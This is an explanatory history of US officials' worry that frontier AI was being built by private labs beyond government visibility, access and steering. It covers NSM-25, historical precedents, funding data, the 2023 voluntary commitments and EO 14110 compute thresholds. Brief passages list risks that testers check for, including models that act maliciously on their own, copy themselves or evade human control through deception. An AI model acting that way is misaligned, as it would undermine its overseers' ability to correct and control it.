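# Biden officials' concern that transformative AI was being built outside government control

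## What the officials were worried about

On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden issued a memorandum on artificial intelligence to the American agencies that handle defence, intelligence and foreign policy. His aides presented it as the country's first national security strategy for the technology. Officials were worried that private companies were building something that might decide the balance of power between nations, and that the government did not pay for the work, employ the people doing it or supervise them.

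Officials worried that the government might find out too late that a commercial AI product could help someone make a biological weapon. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden asked government testers to look for that ability, for skill in offensive hacking, and for models that could act maliciously on their own. Officials also worried that the government might be slow to buy useful technology. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held on the eve of the memorandum's release, an anonymous senior official told reporters that failing to adopt the companies' systems could expose the United States to "strategic surprise" by rivals such as China.

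Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, made the case in public. The adviser is the president's chief aide on security policy and leads the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates the defence, intelligence and diplomatic agencies. AI took up a fairly small part of Sullivan's time for most of those years, but he met the heads of all the leading AI companies, along with investors, academics and technologists who doubted the excitement. In an August 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he recalled that early demonstrations of language models had made an impression on him.

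Ben Buchanan supplied much of the technical argument. He had been a professor at Georgetown University before joining the National Security Council staff as director for technology and national security, and was White House special adviser for AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). In another podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that he, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins were in a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI. This was well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and most of Washington took notice.

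### Frontier AI and the terms around it

The systems that worried these officials are very large mathematical functions. To make one, a company feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data while a training program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, even a stolen one, and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training or getting help from its maker. Biden therefore classed weights among the "critical technical artifacts", information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's abilities.

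Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It requires thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Buchanan traced his conviction about compute to 2020, when Dario Amodei and other researchers, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, published scaling laws. These are regular mathematical relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. If those relationships held, buying more compute was a fairly dependable way to get a more capable model, and the organisations with the most chips, which by 2024 were companies, would lead.

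Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biden's memorandum similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Both definitions depend on the date, and models that were at the frontier in 2024 are ordinary now. Only a handful of firms can afford to train frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (later SpaceXAI). People in the field call these firms "the labs".

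The term "general purpose" in that definition distinguishes newer AI from the kind the Pentagon had used for decades. The older kind was mostly supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on labelled examples to do one job, such as picking out vehicles in photographs. When defence officials said they already did AI, Buchanan thought they were right about the older kind. He was concerned about the newer kind, in which a single model can write code, summarise intelligence reports and answer questions about chemistry. Biden called this a "paradigm shift within the AI field" and said it had occurred "mostly outside of Government".

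The officials were partly worried about systems that did not yet exist. Transformative AI could change the economy, science and warfare on the scale of an industrial revolution. Officials usually said "powerful AI", and used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most mental work) with some reluctance. Sullivan thought policy had to allow for the serious possibility that such systems would arrive within a few years, though he did not predict that they would.

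A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. Engineers who design nuclear warheads need one, so the government knows who they are and can punish them for revealing secrets. Engineers at AI labs don't need one to train a frontier model. Sullivan was referring to this when he told reporters, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI development was happening outside government and without security clearances. People without clearances also cannot see what the government knows about weapons. Lab employees had told Buchanan that they lacked expertise on how AI and biology might combine and would welcome help from specialists in the Energy and Defense departments.

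A national security memorandum is a written order from the president that binds only federal agencies. Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, ordered the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release, but he had to make the testing "subject to private sector cooperation" because the memorandum could not bind companies.

### Four meanings of control

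AI can be "outside government control" in four different senses, and Buchanan touched on all of them in one answer at a December 2024 conference of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he says that the Defense Department had not funded the technology, that many people in government understood it less well than their predecessors had understood earlier inventions, that agencies still had to work out how to bring it in, and that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". These are separate problems, and a government can solve one without solving the others.

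Companies are paying for AI development. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at the conference, put the capital spending that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned for 2025 at $300 billion. Spending has kept growing. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers suggested that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

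Visibility is what the government knows about the systems that companies are building and what those systems can do. A year after the memorandum, it was still poor, according to CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Its researchers found that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". Reports from the labs help only if someone in an agency can read them critically, so visibility depends heavily on state capacity, meaning the staff, skills, computers, money and procedures that a government needs to carry out its decisions. Buchanan estimated that the administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up this capacity, which was low to begin with. The host of The Cognitive Revolution told Sullivan he had heard that White House staff had no ChatGPT or similar tool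 at work and ran their queries at home. Sullivan acknowledged the disconnect and added that he had used such tools far less in office than he did afterwards.

Access is the government's ability to test or use a model. It covers testing before public release (pre-deployment testing) and everyday use by agencies, including on classified networks. Companies can limit this access, but so can the government's own rules. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the White House was looking for a way around the government's ban on Anthropic products so that federal agencies could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

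Steering is the ability to influence what companies build, how they secure it and who may use it. It is the most contested of the four. President Donald Trump began his second term by removing constraints on AI companies. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

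Buchanan argued at CSIS that when the Defense Department paid for a technology, the close link between officials and inventors gave the government the capacity to understand the work and shape it. Access was hardly a separate question, because the government was the customer. With AI that funding was missing, so the government had to understand, shape and get access to the technology through laws, contracts, voluntary agreements or purchases.

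Such substitutes tend to give the government one kind of control at a time. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let AISI examine models before release. This gave the government access but no power to steer development, since AISI could not block a release or require a change. It also didn't give the government full visibility, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but not necessarily what the lab intends to train next. The government can also steer an industry without funding it. Buchanan's favourite example was the railroad, where companies and the government worked together on safety standards and the trains ran faster as a result.

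The officials did not ask for state ownership of the labs, though it would in principle have dealt with all four problems. Sullivan described private leadership as in many ways "something to celebrate" and was glad that taxpayers did not have to meet the full cost of training. Buchanan thought it "a wonderful thing", and when Allen cited the $300 billion figure, Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" The officials were content to leave funding to the private sector. They wanted more visibility and access, largely by agreement with the companies, and were cautious about steering. When a reporter on the White House press call asked whether the administration meant to make the labs' voluntary safety promises binding, the official pointed to talks with Congress and said the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

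The officials left open the possibility of going further later. On leaving office, Sullivan said the new relationship between the state and the labs might need to go beyond regulation and support, but he didn't specify how. Buchanan and Collins later proposed a "grand bargain" between the technology industry and the government in a Foreign Affairs essay, which still treated the two as separate parties.

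### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The officials supported their concern by comparing AI with earlier technologies. In a speech on the day of the memorandum's release, Sullivan said that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years came out of public research, funding and procurement. About six weeks later, Buchanan made the stronger claim to a CSIS audience that AI is the first technology of its kind to be developed under private leadership. Both men repeated versions of this claim in 2025, though Buchanan qualified his by calling AI "probably the first one since the railroad".

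Buchanan also attributed the stronger claim to the memorandum itself, though the published text does not go that far. Biden wrote in it that national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, and that the recent shift in AI had happened mostly outside them, but he did not write that this had never happened before.

The two claims need different evidence. To support the weaker one, it is enough to show who pays for and trains frontier models today, and to give a reasonable number of earlier cases in which the government took the lead. An exception or two would not refute it, since "many" allows for exceptions. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to find public money or direction behind every technology that transformed national security, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

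The stronger claim also depends on definitions that the weaker claim can leave vague. Buchanan's December 2024 version is about whether the Defense Department funded the technology, which can be checked against budget records. Sullivan's 2025 version, that the government "really had very little to do with" AI, is broader, and assessing it would also mean considering public research grants, government purchases and university training. Both men acknowledged that the Defense Department had paid for a good deal of AI research in the twentieth century, so the stronger claim can only be about the recent frontier systems, and assessing it requires deciding where that technology begins.

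The officials' practical concern holds even if AI is not the first strategic technology developed without government funding. A government that cannot see what the labs are building has the same problem whether or not an earlier government faced it. An earlier case might even have helped the officials by showing how their predecessors inspected, bought or regulated such a technology.

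## Who built earlier strategic technologies, and how AI moved to private firms

Biden's officials took most of their comparisons from the Second World War and the Cold War. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) listed nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet as fields in which the American government "took an early and critical role". Buchanan gave a similar list of inventions that the Defense Department had funded. Those decades were unusual, since before 1940 governments often got important weapons from private inventors, more than one of whom struggled to get officials' attention.

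### When the government paid

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, cost about $2 billion. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the Army owned the plants, chose the sites, investigated the staff and decided what each scientist could know, and DuPont could not have sold the plutonium to anyone else.

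Congress kept most of this arrangement after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave it ownership of the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and barred patents on atomic weapons. It also created a category of secret information called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production and use of fissionable material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even somebody who has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until officials release it. When Biden issued his memorandum, Congress had passed no comparable law for discoveries about how to train a frontier model.

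Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 by letting companies build and run power reactors under federal licences. By then the government had worked with the technology for more than a decade, and the officials who wrote the licences could consult laboratory scientists who understood reactors at least as well as the applicants did.

Radar also came largely out of government work. Several countries' armed forces were developing it in the 1930s. In September 1940 a British delegation brought the cavity magnetron to Washington, a hand-sized generator of powerful microwaves that physicists at the University of Birmingham had built under an Admiralty contract. A federal committee then paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set up the Radiation Laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people and designed about half of the radar used in the war. Because officials had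 set the problems and read the results, they did not have to ask a company what radar could do.

The Defense Department began the Global Positioning System in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. Because it owned the satellites, it could give civilians a less accurate signal than its own forces received, and it did so until President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. Thousands of private companies make receivers and maps, but they all depend on the American military's signal.

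A government can pay for an invention without keeping control of it, as happened with the internet. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), paid for the ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. It also paid for the work of Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, who in 1974 published a method for separate networks to exchange data. The National Science Foundation ran the main American backbone from the mid-1980s and restricted commercial traffic on it. In 1995 it handed that role to private carriers. The government's own grantees and programme managers had designed the network, so the government understood it well, but after the handover it had little say in what companies built on it.

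### The chip industry and its first customer

The government influenced the microchip industry mainly as a buyer. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation history of the industry, found that public money had produced almost none of the main inventions. In the 1950s each branch of the armed forces ran its own programme to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on one between 1957 and 1963, the Navy tried thin films, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated it in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the military was interested. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent on a version that could be mass-produced.

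Private customers were doubtful. IBM, the largest of them, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. For a few years the federal government was almost the whole market. Slomovic gives these figures, of which the first three years are estimates:

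| Year | Federal share | Shipped for federal use ($ million) | All integrated circuits shipped ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

Federal purchases grew almost thirtyfold over those six years, but the federal share fell because other customers started buying. For all semiconductors, including single transistors, the federal share peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973.

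While the government was its main customer, it had a good deal of influence over the semiconductor industry. In the later 1950s, the military paid about twice what private buyers paid for semiconductors, which made it worthwhile for companies to enter the business. It wanted devices that worked at high temperatures, which pushed manufacturers from germanium to silicon. It also insisted on a second supplier for important parts, so know-how spread between companies. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that $2 million of early government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies that expected a military market.

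As the government's share fell, so did its influence. Chipmakers lost interest in military orders because the quantities were unpredictable, the parts had to withstand radiation, and the supplier had to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. The Pentagon struggled to keep up with the best commercial technology. By 1979, 45 years before Biden's memorandum, it was already a minor customer for chips it could not do without. That year it started a programme for very fast military chips, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, citing the security restrictions that might come with it.

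### Technologies that began in private hands

In the nineteenth century, private firms made some of the best artillery in the world. Alfred Krupp, a steelmaker in Essen, began making cannon from cast steel in the 1840s with his firm's own money. The Prussian army did not place a large order until 1859, and Krupp also sold guns to foreign governments. Britain tried to bring its leading gunmaker into government service. In 1859 William Armstrong gave the government his patents for a rifled, breech-loading gun in exchange for a knighthood, a government post overseeing the manufacture of such guns, and guaranteed orders for his works near Newcastle. The government ended the arrangement about four years later. Armstrong's firm then sold its guns abroad, including to both sides in the American Civil War.

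Guglielmo Marconi founded his radio company in London in 1897. By the First World War it was the leading firm in long-distance radio, and its American subsidiary handled much of the traffic to and from the United States. The US Navy took over American stations in 1917. After the war the Secretary of the Navy asked Congress to make public ownership permanent, but Congress refused. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its most powerful transmitters to Marconi's companies, but naval officers persuaded it not to. It instead set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought the Marconi subsidiary. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20% of its shares and allowed a government representative to attend board meetings.

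Orville and Wilbur Wright paid for their aeroplane with profits from their bicycle shop. The War Department had put $50,000 into a rival machine by the astronomer Samuel Langley, which fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. The brothers offered their invention to the department in 1905 without success. The Army signed a contract with them in 1908 and accepted its first aircraft in 1909. By the time the United States entered the war in 1917, the Wright and Curtiss companies had been fighting over patents for years, and other manufacturers feared being sued. The government's aeronautics committee then helped arrange a patent pool. Manufacturers who joined could use each other's patents for a set fee per aircraft, initially $200, most of which went to the Wright and Curtiss interests. Congress had voted $1 million that spring so that the government could buy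 or seize patents if necessary, which presumably helped the companies agree.

Germany's explosives in the First World War depended on a process that the chemical company BASF had developed for fertiliser. Fritz Haber, a university chemist funded by BASF, showed in 1909 that he could make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the company's engineer Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process. BASF opened its first plant in 1913. When the British blockade cut off natural nitrates from Chile the next year, the German government paid BASF to convert its ammonia into the raw material for explosives, and later helped finance a much larger plant at Leuna. In 1916 the US Congress voted $20 million for American nitrate plants. One at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, attempted Haber's process but never worked properly, because the government had the money but not BASF's know-how.

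The transistor is the best evidence for Buchanan's argument that the government gains knowledge of a technology by funding it. Scientists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947 while looking for better telephone switches. Managers there feared that the military would classify it and keep it for weapons, so they told officials only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic points out that they could do this only because they had used no government money. The government moved to give Bell a development contract as soon as it heard, and in 1956 the Army committed $14 million to help twelve firms improve production. The same year, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents to other American firms without charge. However, Bell already had ties to the government because it was a regulated monopoly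 and had done a large amount of government work on wartime radar.

Civilian encryption is a less clear-cut case. For much of the Cold War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few outside rivals. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and researchers at MIT followed with a practical system. The NSA did not control this work, but the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, had given grants to both groups. British government cryptographers had found the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret.

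Once companies and hobbyists began putting strong encryption into ordinary software, the US government tried to restrain them. It controlled exports of the software as if it were a weapon and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his free program PGP spread abroad. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while leaving officials a way to obtain the keys. Hardly anyone bought the chip. Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in 1996, and in 2000 officials lifted most of the export restrictions. Software was much harder to control than artillery because, as with model weights, anyone with a copy could make another.

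### Is AI the first?

Private companies led some strategic technologies before AI, including aircraft and radio. Buchanan partly concedes this in his remark about the railroad.

The narrower claim that AI is the first such technology since 1940 looks better. The bomb, radar, satellites and the early internet all support it. Private researchers invented the transistor and the integrated circuit, but within a few years the government was paying for development or buying much of the output. The microprocessor fits the claim less well. Intel began developing it for a Japanese calculator maker and introduced it in 1971. The federal government was not its sponsor or main customer, and bought only 13% of American semiconductors that year, but the device was soon used in many kinds of weapons. It also made the personal computer possible, so personal computing is an odd item on Sullivan's list, although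 the Pentagon paid for some early research on screens and the mouse.

The military had built up the industry that produced the microprocessor, so a defender of the claim could argue that past federal funding keeps the microprocessor from counting as a private technology. But Sullivan acknowledged in the same speech that AI also grew out of such support, so by that reasoning frontier AI doesn't count either. "First since 1940" therefore fails too, unless AI is held to a looser standard than chips.

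The remaining claim is that AI combines breadth and speed in a way that earlier privately led technologies did not. Private companies had led a very general technology before. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, and Sullivan included electrification among the earlier leaps he compared to AI. But American factories took about forty years to switch most of their machinery to electric motors, which gave governments time to set up utility commissions and safety codes. Nearly fourteen years passed between the first flight and the aircraft patent pool, and as recently as fourteen years ago, the most impressive AI systems were still learning to label photographs.

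In his speech, Sullivan separately named three things that set AI apart: its rapid development, its unpredictable course, and its leadership by private companies. Private leadership alone had plenty of precedents, but combined with the other two it leaves officials less time than their predecessors had to find out what a company has made and decide what to do about it. This combined argument is better than "first ever" and harder to refute, partly because "general" and "fast" are matters of degree. It is also closer to what some sympathetic experts wrote at the time. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), an annotated edition of the memorandum, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that companies were making the decisions "more so than with previous tech-driven paradigm shifts". He contrasted the labs, which sell mostly to other companies, with traditional defence contractors, whose ultimate client is the government.

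Sullivan's original sentence, that many of the leaps of the past 80 years came out of public research, funding and procurement, needs no repair.

### From Pentagon grants to company laboratories

The American military paid for AI research almost from the beginning. The Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks that he presented in 1958. From 1962 ARPA gave large grants to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and let the researchers choose most of their own problems. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on machine vision, speech recognition, software that imitated expert judgement, and a self-driving vehicle. The programme fell well short of its goals, but it trained a generation of researchers and produced some useful work. Military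 planners used an AI scheduling program called DART to move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA officials later said DART had repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

DARPA's research funding was still leading to consumer technology in the 2000s. The agency paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to develop a software office assistant that could learn. SRI spun off part of this work as Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

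The turn came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their system got about 15% of the images wrong by the contest's main measure, against 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Neither the Pentagon nor a large company had run the project, though the Canadian government had supported Hinton's research for years while neural networks were out of fashion.

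Google hired all three within months. It bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges from Elon Musk and other wealthy backers, and later turned to Microsoft for money and computers. The companies had reason to move first, because they already owned data centres and enormous collections of text and images, and better predictions immediately improved their search results and advertising. As companies acted on the scaling laws, the cost of a serious attempt rose beyond what a university could pay, which gave professors with good ideas a strong reason to take them to a company.

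Given this history, Sullivan overstated the case when he later said on The Cognitive Revolution that the government had very little to do with AI. The government had little to do with training the recent models, but it had funded much of the field in which their makers learned their trade. American national laboratories also did early research on the extreme ultraviolet light that manufacturers use to print the most advanced chips. The government still helps to train scientists: federal agencies supported about 14% of graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from an association of American biological societies.

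### Who pays now

Companies have overtaken the federal government in funding research generally, and the shift began long before ChatGPT. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two thirds of American research and development. In 2024 it paid for about 19% ($148 billion of $792 billion, in 2017 dollars), and businesses paid for 75%. These figures come from *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, published by NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science.

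Adjusted for inflation, the federal research budget was nearly twice as large in 2024 as in 1964. But the economy grew much faster, and NCSES calculated that federal research spending fell from 1.86% of national output to 0.63%. The government is still the largest funder of basic research, with about 41% of the total. Its funding for research by businesses fell from $54 billion in 1987 to $28 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars, while its funding for universities more than tripled. The business funding matters here because the close link Buchanan described between officials and inventors was largely with company engineers working on federal contracts.

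In AI the imbalance is greater. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models released worldwide in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), collaborations between companies and universities made five, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and historical importance. The list may therefore omit less publicised academic work, but it would have to omit many such models to change the overall result.

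Outsiders also learn less about these models than they used to. Stanford HAI found that developers had not released the training code for 80 of the 95 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their most expensive systems. In the 2010s a government scientist could follow much of the field by reading papers, but papers now omit many of the details an official would most need to judge what a lab can do.

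The private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Early in that period, governments owned some of the leading machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge. Public capacity grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. In a separate data set that counts AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies on that list, so an official who wanted to know how much a lab had would also need to ask the companies it rents from.

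Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to calculations from their results in Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. A wider count of five companies, in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, came to as much as $828 billion. Investors had begun to worry about whether they would get their money back. Because AI is privately financed, shareholders could slow its development in a way that no federal agency had managed.

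The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists the president's fiscal 2026 request for AI research and development as $2.8 billion across all participating agencies, including the Pentagon. At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend that much in about 30 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' figure includes construction worldwide, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, while the federal figure covers only research and excludes what agencies pay to use AI. Even so, no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 200 to 1. The council said that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments".

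Other federal plans are similar in size. Scientific American reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee the government would spend $5 billion on promoting AI in science, although he expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. In April 2026 the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. According to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026), the same budget requested about $1.5 trillion for defence, roughly twice what the four companies planned to invest that year. Washington could afford to build frontier AI on the companies' scale if it cut enough other spending.

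## First efforts to learn what the labs were building, 2022–2023

Biden's officials first asked where the technology might lead and later asked the labs what they were doing, but they did not try to match the companies' spending. In under two years, they went from meeting secretly among themselves to making a legal demand for information.

### The Situation Room exercise and the early demonstrations

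In 2022 Sullivan began a planning exercise to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Most public information about it comes from interviews he gave after leaving office. He said in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to predict what the United States and China would do in an AI race, "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. The Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments took part, as did the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The scenarios and results are still secret.

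Sullivan did not mention any companies among the participants. In January 2026 a reporter asked him, for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, whether officials had ever run a scenario in which the private sector's interests prevailed over the government's. He replied that they had assumed American limits on selling advanced chips to China would stay in place. By then Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had persuaded Trump to let the company sell its second most powerful chip there, with the government taking a 25% cut. Sullivan said he had perhaps suffered "a failure of imagination". An exercise that pits governments against each other can help officials plan for Beijing's next move, but it is less useful for deciding how to deal with the companies that own the technology.

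The labs showed officials what their models could do. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that these demonstrations began early in his time as national security adviser. He said he could understand a description of a language model's abilities, but seeing them live affected him differently. He doubted that demonstrations would affect Congress as much, since in his view it tends to act on complicated subjects only after a real-world event, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

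Buchanan heard a general warning from the labs more than any particular request. In Klein's New York Times podcast interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he recalled them saying that they were inventing something very powerful and the government should get ready. The closest they came to a specific demand was asking for help getting enough electricity.

Officials learned some of what the labs were building from demonstrations and warnings, but the labs chose what to show and when. An official could be impressed by a model without knowing how large the next one would be or how well the lab protected its weights.

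### From a meeting to written promises

On May 4, 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in, and the White House (2023) listed Sullivan among the officials present, along with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the president's senior advisers on economic policy, domestic policy and science. The group discussed how open companies should be with policymakers and the public, how to check that AI systems were safe, and how to protect them from attack.

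Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, according to WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023). The executives agreed to keep talking to the administration but did not announce any specific commitments that day.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted in July 2023. The most important for national security was a promise to test new models by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The companies agreed to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights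 from hackers and disloyal employees, and to publish reports on significant new models.

These promises left large gaps in what the government would learn. They covered only models more powerful overall than anything already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or its existing rivals. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information and to join a forum for developing common standards, where they would engage with governments "as appropriate". A lab could have kept all its promises without telling officials that it was about to train a much larger model.

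Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had published up to the end of 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

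A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found bad security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the 11 also did little model development of their own. The low score is still a problem for a policy that relies on promises, because outsiders could not tell which labs guarded their weights well.

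### What Biden ordered the labs to report

The White House had called the July commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order. Such orders instruct federal agencies, and can affect companies when an existing law gives the president power over them. Most of the order dealt with civil rights, workers, the government's own use of AI and similar matters. But section 4.2, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the labs. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry and collect information from it for national defence.

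The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. His examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

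Each company had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce any dangers it found.

Until federal standards for these tests existed, companies had to hand over whatever results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

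Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster (a group of machines linked closely enough to train a model together) had to report its location and computing power, so the rule also covered the companies that rent computers to the labs.

The duty to report planned training gave officials advance notice of new models, which AISI's later tests of finished models could not provide. Biden also told the Energy Department to build its own tools for testing whether models could create nuclear, biological and chemical threats, so that the government could judge the companies' results. He gave no agency the power to stop a training run or block a release.

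### How the thresholds worked

A lab can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take. Biden therefore set temporary thresholds in numbers of operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. Labs had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

For most language models, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

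operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That adds up to six operations. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

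6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

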